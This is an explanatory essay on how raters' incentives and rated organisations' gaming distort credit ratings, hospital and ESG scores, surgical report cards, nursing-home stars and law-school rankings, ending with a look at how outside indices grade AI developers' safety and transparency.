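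Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged borrowers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared ratings of bonds that both agencies rated, before and after S&P also began charging borrowers. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but they rose after the change and the difference disappeared. Because the two agencies were rating the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the borrower's finances can't easily explain the result. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from leniency, namely those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

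*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable explanation. Borrowers may give more private information to the agencies they pay, so a higher rating could be better informed. Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically later earned higher profits, and those agencies became more accurate and timely than investor-paid agencies at predicting default.

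Both studies could be right. If an agency raises every grade by one notch, the order of borrowers stays the same, so the agency can become better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones while becoming too generous to all of them. The inflated grades would be harmless for an investor who only wants to know which of two bonds is safer, but they would matter a great deal to a regulator who lets banks buy anything rated BBB− or better.

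More recent evidence comes from towns, school districts and other public borrowers in Texas, whose records show what they paid Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023), in *Rating Agency Fees*, found that borrowers who paid more than expected got better ratings, after adjusting for credit risk and the complexity of the debt. A borrower might have paid more because it needed extra work that the researchers couldn't see. Still, this debt is fairly simple, so the finding counts against the view that payment distorts ratings only when the product is complicated.

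Competition between rating agencies does not necessarily improve ratings, because when the borrower is the customer, agencies can compete by being lenient. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default.

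However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) adjusted for this kind of problem when it re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, so the 2011 result is not settled. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, did. The effect of a new competitor probably depends on which agency it is and how closely regulators are watching.

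### Mortgage securities before 2008

The worst failures were in structured debt, which banks make by pooling loans and dividing the income into slices called tranches. The junior tranches take the first losses, which protects the senior ones. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) often repeats the process with a pool of tranches from other deals.

Suppose a bank pools $100 million of debt and, under the agency's model, $70 million can be rated AAA because the other $30 million will absorb any likely losses. If the agency allows $80 million instead, the bank can sell another $10 million at AAA prices, but only $20 million now protects the AAA investors from losses.

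Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one of the top agencies frequently made upward adjustments beyond its main model, which enlarged the AAA tranches. Likely reasons did not explain these adjustments well, though an agency can have good reasons to adjust for what a model leaves out. The agency adjusted most where its model had produced the smallest AAA tranches. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades, which would be surprising if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

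According to White, the agencies advised the banks on which loans would earn which ratings, so in effect they helped design the products they then graded. They also lost business when they were strict. Moody's, for example, lost market share in securities backed by commercial mortgages in 2007 after it tightened its standards.

By the end of June 2009, 90 percent of the CDO tranches that S&P had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had lost that grade, and 80 percent had fallen below investment grade. For simpler mortgage securities from the same years, the figures were 63 and 52 percent.

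Shopping among honest agencies cannot account for failures this large. A fall from AAA to below BBB− is at least ten notches. For the best of three honest ratings to be ten notches too high on average, σ would have to be about twelve notches, which is more than half of the scale. Some of the fall was bad luck, since American house prices fell sharply, but the agencies must also have shared a mistake, loosened their standards, or both. *The Credit Rating Crisis* still finds signs that shopping played some part. CDO tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if other agencies had offered lower ratings.

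Bonds that Moody's had rated A, two steps below AAA on its main scale, defaulted at very different rates depending on the type of debt. Over thirty years, according to Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011), no government borrower with this rating defaulted, compared with 1.8 percent of corporate bonds and 27.2 percent of structured debt.

### Would raters do better if investors paid?

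*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which the firms it rates pay, with Rapid Ratings, which investors pay through subscriptions, and found mixed results. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to spot borrowers at risk of default, even after the researchers allowed for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers' risk more accurately.

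Comparing just two agencies, however, can't separate the effect of payment from that of skill. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. If the payment model determined quality, S&P and Fitch should have differed from Egan-Jones in the same direction. White adds that the large agencies were already slow to change their ratings in the 1930s, when investors still paid, so payment by borrowers can't be the only cause of the slowness.

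Investors have their own interests too. A fund that owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, and a fund betting against the borrower wants it to fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants playing raters leaned towards their client's position, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

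The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays as the stronger and less biased system. Its main evidence is that, even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, which did not protect investors who bought AAA bonds expecting almost no risk.

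### Analysts whose banks had sold the shares

Share analysts face a similar conflict when they work for an underwriter, a bank that a company pays to sell its new shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Michaely and Womack compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently gone public. Shares recommended by the underwriter's analysts did worse than those recommended by analysts at other firms, and investors did not fully allow for the bias. The gap was more than 55 percent after two years, according to The Independent's account of the research.

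Of fourteen large brokers that recommended both their own clients and other companies, twelve did better with the other companies. This comparison holds each broker's general skill constant, which helps rule out the possibility that the underwriters just had worse analysts.

It still doesn't prove the analysts were lying. As in ratings shopping, a company choosing an underwriter is likely to pick a bank that thinks highly of it, so a bank may win most of its business from companies it honestly overrates.

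*Conflict or Credibility* argues instead that conflicted research helped investors. The underwriter has seen inside information that the company cannot easily publish without risking a lawsuit, and a favourable report is a credible way to pass on the good news. If that were the main effect, underwriters' recommendations should have done better than those of non-underwriters, but in Michaely and Womack's sample they did worse.

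### Does reputation keep an agency honest?

The usual defence of the issuer-pays model is the theory behind Coffee's gatekeepers. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises it as the claim that no single fee could be worth the loss of investors' confidence. In the inequality *F* < *e*(*R* + *D*), *F* is now the agency's gain from inflating a rating, while *e* is still the chance of exposure, *R* the reputation at stake and *D* the damages.

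The defence works well for ordinary bonds. Suppose an agency's reputation is worth $2 billion, a company's fee is $200,000 and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will expose an inflated rating. Inflating the rating then has an expected cost of $200 million, even if the agency pays no damages, and no sensible agency would risk that for $200,000. White thinks reputation did keep the conflict of interest in check for about three decades, because the agencies had thousands of customers and other people could check the ratings of ordinary bonds. The main complaint in those years was that agencies were too harsh. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, alleging that it had deliberately underrated the district's bonds because the district had not asked it to rate them. The courts dismissed the case.

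Structured debt changed both sides of the inequality. A handful of investment banks arranged most of the deals, and each could threaten to take all its business elsewhere. The products were so opaque that outsiders were unlikely to spot errors quickly. If *F* is now $100 million of business a year and *e* is 2 percent, the expected cost of inflating is only $40 million, so an agency that cares only about money will inflate. Damages were unlikely to make up the difference, since the agencies called their ratings "opinions" and claimed the free-speech protection American law gives publishers.

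The aftermath of 2008 is a good test of how much reputation an agency loses when its ratings prove wrong. Regulators and investors blamed the large agencies for one of the worst failures in financial history, yet their share of all ratings fell only from 98.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 percent at the end of 2012, according to SEC figures reported by Carrier Management (2013). So *R* seems to have been much smaller than the defence assumes. Partnoy's theory predicts this, because customers who are buying a regulatory licence have no reason to leave an agency that was wrong. But some may have stayed because they thought the smaller agencies were no better. S&P and Moody's did eventually pay settlements to the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes.

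### What the reforms changed

Regulators first addressed the conflict of interest. In 2008 and 2009, the SEC issued rules that stopped agencies from rating structured products they had helped to design, kept analysts out of fee negotiations, and made agencies publish more about their methods and track records. In 2014 the SEC also barred sales and marketing considerations from influencing a rating. *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies* objects that every employee wants the firm to succeed, so a zealous enforcement lawyer could accuse almost anyone of breaking this rule. None of these measures stops a borrower from choosing the agency it expects to rate it most favorably.

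The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed Partnoy's advice more closely. It required American regulators to stop relying on ratings, and it increased the SEC's oversight of the agencies. But in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argued that the reforms had failed because regulators had thwarted them "at every turn".

Much of the licence survives in insurance, where the capital that an American insurer must hold still depends on ratings. Insurers have been buying more private credit, which is lending that does not pass through public markets. Much of it has only a private letter rating, which the contract stops the agency from disclosing widely. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) calls these ratings critical for calculating insurers' capital. This is worrying because the ratings have regulatory force, but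 most people who might notice an error can't see them. The secrecy makes *e* in the inequality smaller.

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which issues many such ratings, answered its critics in June 2026. *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reports that the agency's private ratings have been as stable as its public ones, scoring 96.1 and 96 percent on KBRA's own measure. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agency that never corrected an inflated rating would score perfectly on stability. Default rates at each grade would be better evidence.

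The SEC still examines the agencies every year and released its latest staff report on them in April 2026 (*Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). It has also been cautious about letting smaller agencies expand. On 12 August 2026 it declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities, although the firm can still rate companies, banks and insurers (Egan-Jones 2026). The market remains concentrated. S&P issued 50 percent of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's issued 31.7 percent, according to SEC figures quoted by Egan-Jones, which has an obvious interest in publicizing them.

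### Did payment or complexity do more harm?

Payment can distort ratings of simple debt, as the 1974 switch and the Texas fees suggest, but disaster came only decades later, with structured debt. Complexity may not explain the whole gap in default rates between Moody's A-rated corporate bonds and its A-rated structured debt, because structured debt also brought larger profits and a few powerful customers, which increased the pressure from payment. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with investor-paid ratings of structured debt, which none of the studies above covers.

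A lottery could help show whether ratings of structured bonds fail mainly because the bonds are complex or because the borrower chooses the agency. In 2012 the SEC reported to Congress on "assigned" ratings, in which somebody other than the borrower chooses. A regulator could assign agencies at random, for a fixed fee, to half of all new bonds, both ordinary and structured, let the other borrowers choose as they do now, and compare how often bonds with the same grade default. If structured bonds did equally badly whoever chose the agency, complexity would be the main problem. If they did much worse when the borrower chose, the borrower's power over the agency would be to blame. Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts that choice would make little difference for ordinary bonds and a large one for structured debt.

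Borrowers who chose their own agency should also have to file every preliminary rating they received, including unpublished ones. If each agency's ratings were accurate on average once the unpublished ones were included, the inflation would come from borrowers shopping among honest agencies. If the ratings were still too high, the agencies would be at fault, through leniency or a shared mistake. The lottery would have to run through at least one recession, because highly rated bonds seldom default in good years.

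## Do ratings measure quality, and do firms improve quality or the score?

Anyone can eventually check a bond rating, because the borrower either repays or defaults, but no single event shows whether a hospital is good. A hospital may be excellent at heart surgery and poor at preventing infections, so each rater has to decide what to count.

### How often hospital raters disagree

*National hospital ratings systems share few common scores* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four American systems, run by U.S. News, the magazine Consumer Reports, the private company Healthgrades, and the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that grades hospitals on safety. Of the 844 hospitals that were high performers in at least one system, only 10 percent were high performers in a second, and none was in all four. According to HealthExec's *Hospital ranking systems vary widely*, 27 hospitals got a top rating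 from one system and a low one from another.

The four systems set out to measure different things. Leapfrog focused on safety, for example, and U.S. News partly on reputation among doctors. The lists also differed in length. The American Hospital Association notes that the Healthgrades list was its 100 Best Hospitals. Most of the 844 hospitals therefore could not have been on it, however good they were.

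A newer comparison, *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem of length because both of its main raters grade most hospitals on a five-step scale. It compares Medicare's star ratings with Leapfrog's letter grades for 2,384 hospitals. The two grades differed 70 percent of the time, and by two or more steps 25 percent of the time. Eight hospitals had an A from Leapfrog and one star from Medicare. If the same grades had been assigned at random, they would have differed 76 percent of the time, and by two or more steps 35 percent of the time. So the two raters agree on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance, though they do better at avoiding large disagreements.

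Raters disagree even about plain facts. Leapfrog recorded surgical objects left inside patients at 198 of these hospitals and Healthgrades at 444, but only 164 were in both groups. Different time periods probably explain part of the gap. Healthgrades, Leapfrog and U.S. News also charge hospitals to use their ratings in advertising, which gives each of them a reason to rate many hospitals highly.

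Hospital grades do contain some information. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, which covers 1,390 hospitals, found that patients rated hospitals with an A from Leapfrog higher than those with a B, and those with a B higher than those with a C. Raters also agree more at the top. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How US News' top hospitals fared with CMS star ratings* (2025), three-quarters of the 20 hospitals on U.S. News's Honor Roll also earned five stars from Medicare, which gave that rating to only 290 hospitals nationwide.

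Combining raters would help if they were all trying to measure the same thing. Suppose each rating is a hospital's true quality plus an independent error, and any two ratings have a correlation of *r*. In the average of *k* ratings, the share of the variation that comes from true quality is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Badr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between Medicare's and Leapfrog's ratings. If four ratings were all correlated at that level, true quality would account for 37 percent of the variation in each and 70 percent of the variation in their average. But if one rater measures safety and another reputation, it is unclear what the average measures.

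### Why two honest raters can rank the same firms differently

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings cover an even wider range of subjects than hospital ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared ratings from six prominent ESG agencies and found pairwise correlations of 0.38 to 0.71. They then sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories to find the source of the disagreement.

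Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement between agencies' ratings, meaning that agencies covered the same topic but judged it by different indicators or data. Another 38 percent came from scope, because some agencies covered topics that others left out. Only 6 percent came from differences in the weight agencies gave to each topic.

An invented example shows how measurement alone can reverse a ranking.

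| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions, tonnes a year | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Annual sales | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Tonnes per $1 million of sales | 100 | 150 |

A rater that compares total emissions will rank Birch first, and one that compares emissions per dollar of sales will rank Alder first. Both raters have the same accurate figures and a sensible reason for their choice of measure.

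Different weights can also reverse a ranking, but only if each firm scores higher than the other on some topic. Suppose both raters give Alder 80 points for pollution and 50 for its treatment of staff, and give Birch 60 and 75. If pollution counts for a share *w* of the total, Alder scores 50 + 30*w* and Birch scores 75 − 15*w*, so Alder comes first when *w* is above about 56 percent and Birch comes first when it is below.

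Berg and colleagues also detected a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its marks for particular topics. An agency that likes a company will tend to mark it up on every topic, which may help explain why weights matter so little in the ESG results. The effect is also a reason to doubt that all of the 56 percent is honest disagreement about method.

Changing the weights in Medicare's summary score for hospitals mostly reorders hospitals that were close together. In *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for 2,700 hospitals 100,000 times, each time with random weights on its 45 measures. On average, five-star hospitals came out at the 89th percentile and one-star hospitals at about the 10th. Nearly half of the hospitals reached the top tenth at least once,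 but a single run out of 100,000 was enough to count, and only 9 percent reached it in at least half of the runs.

Raters may keep disagreeing about ESG even if they do more work. Berg (2025), a later piece also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that the disagreement will persist because ESG, unlike credit risk, has no single outcome that can prove a rater wrong. Ratings of AI developers' safety have the same problem. A rating can still be useful without such an outcome, as long as its users know what it measures and firms have not learned to manipulate it.

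### Surgeons who could choose their patients

A heart surgeon whose patients' death rate is public can lower it by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. New York, which already published hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery, began publishing individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year.

The published rates allow for how ill the patients were. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, explain that New York collects data on roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and uses them to predict each patient's chance of dying. They calculate the adjusted rate as

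actual deaths ÷ predicted deaths × state average.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1 percent risk of dying and ten with a 20 percent risk, and so can expect 2.9 deaths. The risk-adjustment model includes whether patients have diabetes but not how severe it is, so it assigns the ten, who are all diabetic, a 10 percent risk and predicts 1.9 deaths. If the state average is 2.5 percent, the surgeon's adjusted rate will be about 3.8 percent. If the surgeon refuses the ten, he or she can expect 0.9 deaths, the same number the model predicts, and the adjusted rate falls to 2.5 percent. But if the ten have a 30 percent risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all hundred patients rise from 2.9 to 3.9.

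Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the Medicare records of about 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on couldn't affect who was in the sample, because it was made up of people who had heart attacks.

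After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill, relative to the trend elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only healthier patients received the extra operations.

Sicker patients, defined as those with a hospital stay in the year before their heart attack, also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor reopens an artery with a balloon. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, and one of the two main estimates shows more deaths among them. However, sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be treated in teaching hospitals, the kind of matching supporters of report cards had hoped for.

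When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had surgery, as earlier researchers had done, they found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Judged by those patients alone, the report cards would have looked like a success. But in a survey the paper cites, 63 percent of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

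By contrast, *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found no sign that older New Yorkers were losing access to surgery. The share who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5 percent in 1987 to 11.3 percent in 1992, and heart attack patients in New York became more likely to have the operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 percent, compared with 19 percent nationally, although patients had more risk factors than before.

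Some of these findings are compatible, since bypasses can become more common on average even if the sickest patients don't get them. But the two studies conflict on whether surgery patients were becoming sicker, and Peterson's data end in 1992, just as New York began to name surgeons. It is also hard to attribute the whole fall in deaths to the report cards, because Cutler and colleagues cite research that found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which had no report cards.

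Cutler and colleagues compared New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals the state marked as unusually bad lost mainly healthier patients, and the number of high-risk patients they treated did not fall. Their adjusted death rate, which had averaged 3.8 percent, fell by 1.2 percentage points the following year.

This is encouraging, but some of the improvement could be luck. The average hospital performed about 600 bypasses a year and lost about 15 patients, and chance alone would typically change the number of deaths by about four. A hospital with one unlucky year would probably have improved anyway. The comparison also covers only New York hospitals, so it would not show any caution that spread to every surgeon in the state at once.

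Average surgical results can improve without any surgeon getting better if those with poor results leave. New York surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*. Their leaving helps patients if they were bad surgeons, but hurts patients if their results were poor because they took the hardest cases.

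Doctors probably did avoid high-risk patients in the early years, though the extent is uncertain, and later data on other treatments show signs of it. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* found that patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood received mechanical support less often in states with public reporting. They were also more likely to die in hospital in those states, although the difference in deaths was not significant among those who had had a heart attack. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review of the field by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), finds modest improvements in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk cases.

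### Nursing homes that counted their own nurses

Ratings are easier to game when the rated organisation supplies the figures. The US government gives nursing homes one to five stars, based partly on how many staff they have. Until 2018 it relied on each home's unverified report of its staffing in the two weeks before an inspection. Homes could sometimes anticipate inspections and bring in extra staff, as KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* explains.

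In April 2018 Medicare switched to daily payroll records to measure staffing at nursing homes. Of more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12 percent. A quarter of the homes had at least one day in the last three months of 2017 with no registered nurse at work, although Medicare requires one for eight hours every day.

Medicare and the nursing home industry objected that the two methods cover different periods and count hours differently, so the 12 percent is not a clean measure of exaggeration. Some of it may be hours that staff actually worked, but only when an inspection was due. Residents did receive that care, but the rating still misled families about staffing in an ordinary week.

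Medicare awards stars by comparing nursing homes with one another, so many homes kept their ratings even when more accurate figures showed fewer staff than they had reported before.

Medicare also decided in 2018 to cut a home's staffing rating to one star if it went seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, found that 27 percent fewer homes afterward reported days with no registered nurse. But 7 percent more homes reported days on which a registered nurse worked less than the required eight hours, so some homes seem to have done just enough to avoid the penalty. HHS OIG still sees an overall improvement, and residents are better off with a nurse for four hours than with none.

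Payroll data on staffing is also incomplete. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* finds that the official turnover figures miss a growing number of short-term workers.

Homes still report many other measures themselves. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* compared homes' reports with hospital claims for Medicare residents. It found that homes had not reported 43 percent of the falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were also the least likely to have reported these falls, so a family that picks the home with the fewest recorded falls may be picking one that leaves many falls unreported.

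### Law schools that reorganised around a rank

Organisations can often satisfy an outside assessor with paperwork and carry on much as before, which sociologists call buffering. In *The discipline of rankings*, Sauder and Espeland ask why American law schools could not do this with the U.S. News rankings. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's argument that people under constant observation start to police themselves.

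The argument rests on two processes described by Foucault, surveillance and normalisation. Surveillance occurs because applicants, employers and former students can see a school's position, so a dean has to explain any fall to people who know nothing else about the school. Normalisation occurs when a single formula becomes the standard for every school, which makes a school that mainly trains lawyers for its own region look like a weaker version of Yale. Staff may resent the rankings and still be proud when their school rises, which makes the pressure harder to resist.

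Rankings led law schools to change what they did as well as what they reported. Espeland and Sauder describe schools that moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, because the scores counted towards the rank. Some schools placed applicants with weaker scores in part-time programmes, which the formula left out at the time, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise their employment rate. An auditor could have confirmed the resulting figures. The evidence comes largely from interviews, so it is more useful for explaining how rankings put pressure on schools than for measuring how much students gained or lost.

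U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on employment, so a job in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as one in a law firm. Sauder doubted that this would end the problem, calling it "a continual game" in an interview posted by GSRA.

### Making a score harder to game

A firm that wants a better score will usually take the cheaper route. It will improve its quality only if

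cost of improving < cost of gaming + chance of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose a nursing home needs to spend $300,000 a year on nurses to gain a star. It could instead overstate its nursing hours, which costs nothing unless it is caught. With a 1 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $10,000, so the home overstates its hours. If payroll checks raise the chance of getting caught to 40 percent, the expected cost rises to $400,000, and hiring the nurses is cheaper.

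Audits work well against false figures but don't help when accurate figures measure the wrong thing, as at the law schools. Risk adjustment is the usual answer to surgeons who avoid ill patients, but it works only as far as the model includes the risks the surgeon sees. Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards cover everyone with a given illness, whether or not they had an operation, so that a hospital would gain much less by refusing to operate.

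A third remedy is for raters to publish their methods and data. Matt Austin, who led the comparison of four hospital systems, argues in Health Data Management's *Hospital Ratings Data, Methodologies Need to Be Open* that hospitals could then replicate their ratings and see where to improve. Openness also helps outsiders find the raters' mistakes. In 2019, a group of physician scientists graded four hospital rating systems and gave none an A, citing faults that included unvalidated proprietary data, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Inaccuracies revealed in hospital quality rating systems*.

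A published formula also shows firms which numbers to manipulate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a standard ESG rating partly because it would lock in an imperfect measure that firms would learn to exploit. Berg would standardise what companies disclose and leave raters free to interpret it. Disagreement among raters confuses the public, but it has some value because a company has to game each rater's method separately.

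A rater could also publish a long list of possible measures in advance and randomly choose which ones count after the year ends. Hospitals could not safely neglect any measure on the list because they would not know which ones would count.

The EU has taken an approach close to Berg's. Under its regulation on ESG ratings, which has applied since 2 July 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises rating agencies that operate in the EU. Agencies must publish their methods and main assumptions, manage conflicts of interest, and keep their ratings business separate from activities such as consulting. These disclosures should help investors find out why two agencies disagree about a company. The regulation does not prescribe a method, and the supervisor may not interfere with the content of a rating. The regulation also does little about a company that gives every agency the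 same false figure, which is a matter for the rules on companies' own reporting.

### Telling improvement from gaming

The most useful evidence comes from records that the firm had no reason to distort, such as the hospital claims that revealed the unreported falls. If a firm's score rises by ten points while an independent measure on the same scale rises by three, roughly three of the ten points reflect better quality. The independent measure needs to cover everyone affected, including patients a hospital turned away.

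Closely related work that the rating leaves out can also help show whether quality improved. Angioplasty was not on the heart-surgery report cards, and sicker patients received less of it after the cards appeared, which would be odd if hospitals had simply become better at treating heart disease. Another warning sign is results that bunch just on the passing side of a cut-off. If many nursing homes had exactly six days in a quarter without a registered nurse and few had seven, the obvious explanation would be the penalty for reaching seven.

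By these standards, the improvement in Wisconsin's maternity wards after the 2001 public report was probably real, whether or not publication caused it. A hospital can't easily turn away a woman in labour, and the evidence comes from state records. But hospitals supply the information in those records, so a ward could have improved its results a little by recording fewer complications.

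## What outside raters of AI developers can see, and how far they agree

State records let researchers check whether Wisconsin's maternity wards had improved. Nobody publishes comparable records of the harm AI models cause, and the incident reports that developers send to state governments are exempt from public-records law. People who rate AI developers therefore work mostly from what the developers choose to publish. Two non-profits and two university teams have rated developers this way, and in December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan began to publish its own tests of the models.

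### Seven experts and a file of evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, which range from companies' tests for dangerous abilities to their protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, then grade the evidence.

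For the summer 2026 edition, the staff used evidence available by 3 June. Most of it was company documents, research papers, news reports and results on public benchmarks for safety, which are standard sets of test questions. The staff also sent every company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not.

Reviewers graded only the domains in which they had expertise, and they decided individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 and a D is worth 1.0.

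| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

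"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling future models that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic came first in five of the six domains, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment.

The large gaps in the table are probably meaningful, but the small ones aren't. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade from D to D+, its overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or 0.0125, and the two companies would swap places. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven disagreed.

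Two of the indicators have little to do with how careful a company is: whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could do neither and still test its models thoroughly.

The institute acknowledges a bigger problem. It can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't assess precautions that companies rarely discuss, such as how much they spend on protecting model weights from theft. A bad grade may therefore mean that a company takes few precautions or that it doesn't publish them. The institute thinks its benchmarks understate the harm that AI already does, because deaths and psychological damage are hard to count and attribute to AI.

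### Counting what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured openness rather than safety. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers, mostly from American universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

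Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, filled in their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. An AI agent helped them search, and they checked everything it found.

Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The average company had about 31 points at that stage, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57 percent of the time. The researchers therefore seem to have applied the criteria fairly consistently.

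Companies could then reply to their draft scores, and their replies raised the average by almost ten points to 41. Seven companies finished close together in the middle of the ranking, most of them only a few points from the next, so a good reply could move a company up several places. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM's score is evidence of unusual openness but not of unusually safe models, because a company could score well by openly describing terrible safety tests and would score badly if it kept excellent ones secret. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then and he did no further work on the project.

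Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a related team, used much the same method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and marking AI-generated images. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

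A zero on one of these indicators means that the researchers found too little published evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop their own models.

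High scores are also limited evidence, because a company earns the same point on a yes-or-no indicator, such as "Protect children", for a small effort as for a large one.

### Grading the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a better subject for comparison because each company has one main text. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in October 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) derives 65 criteria from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk.

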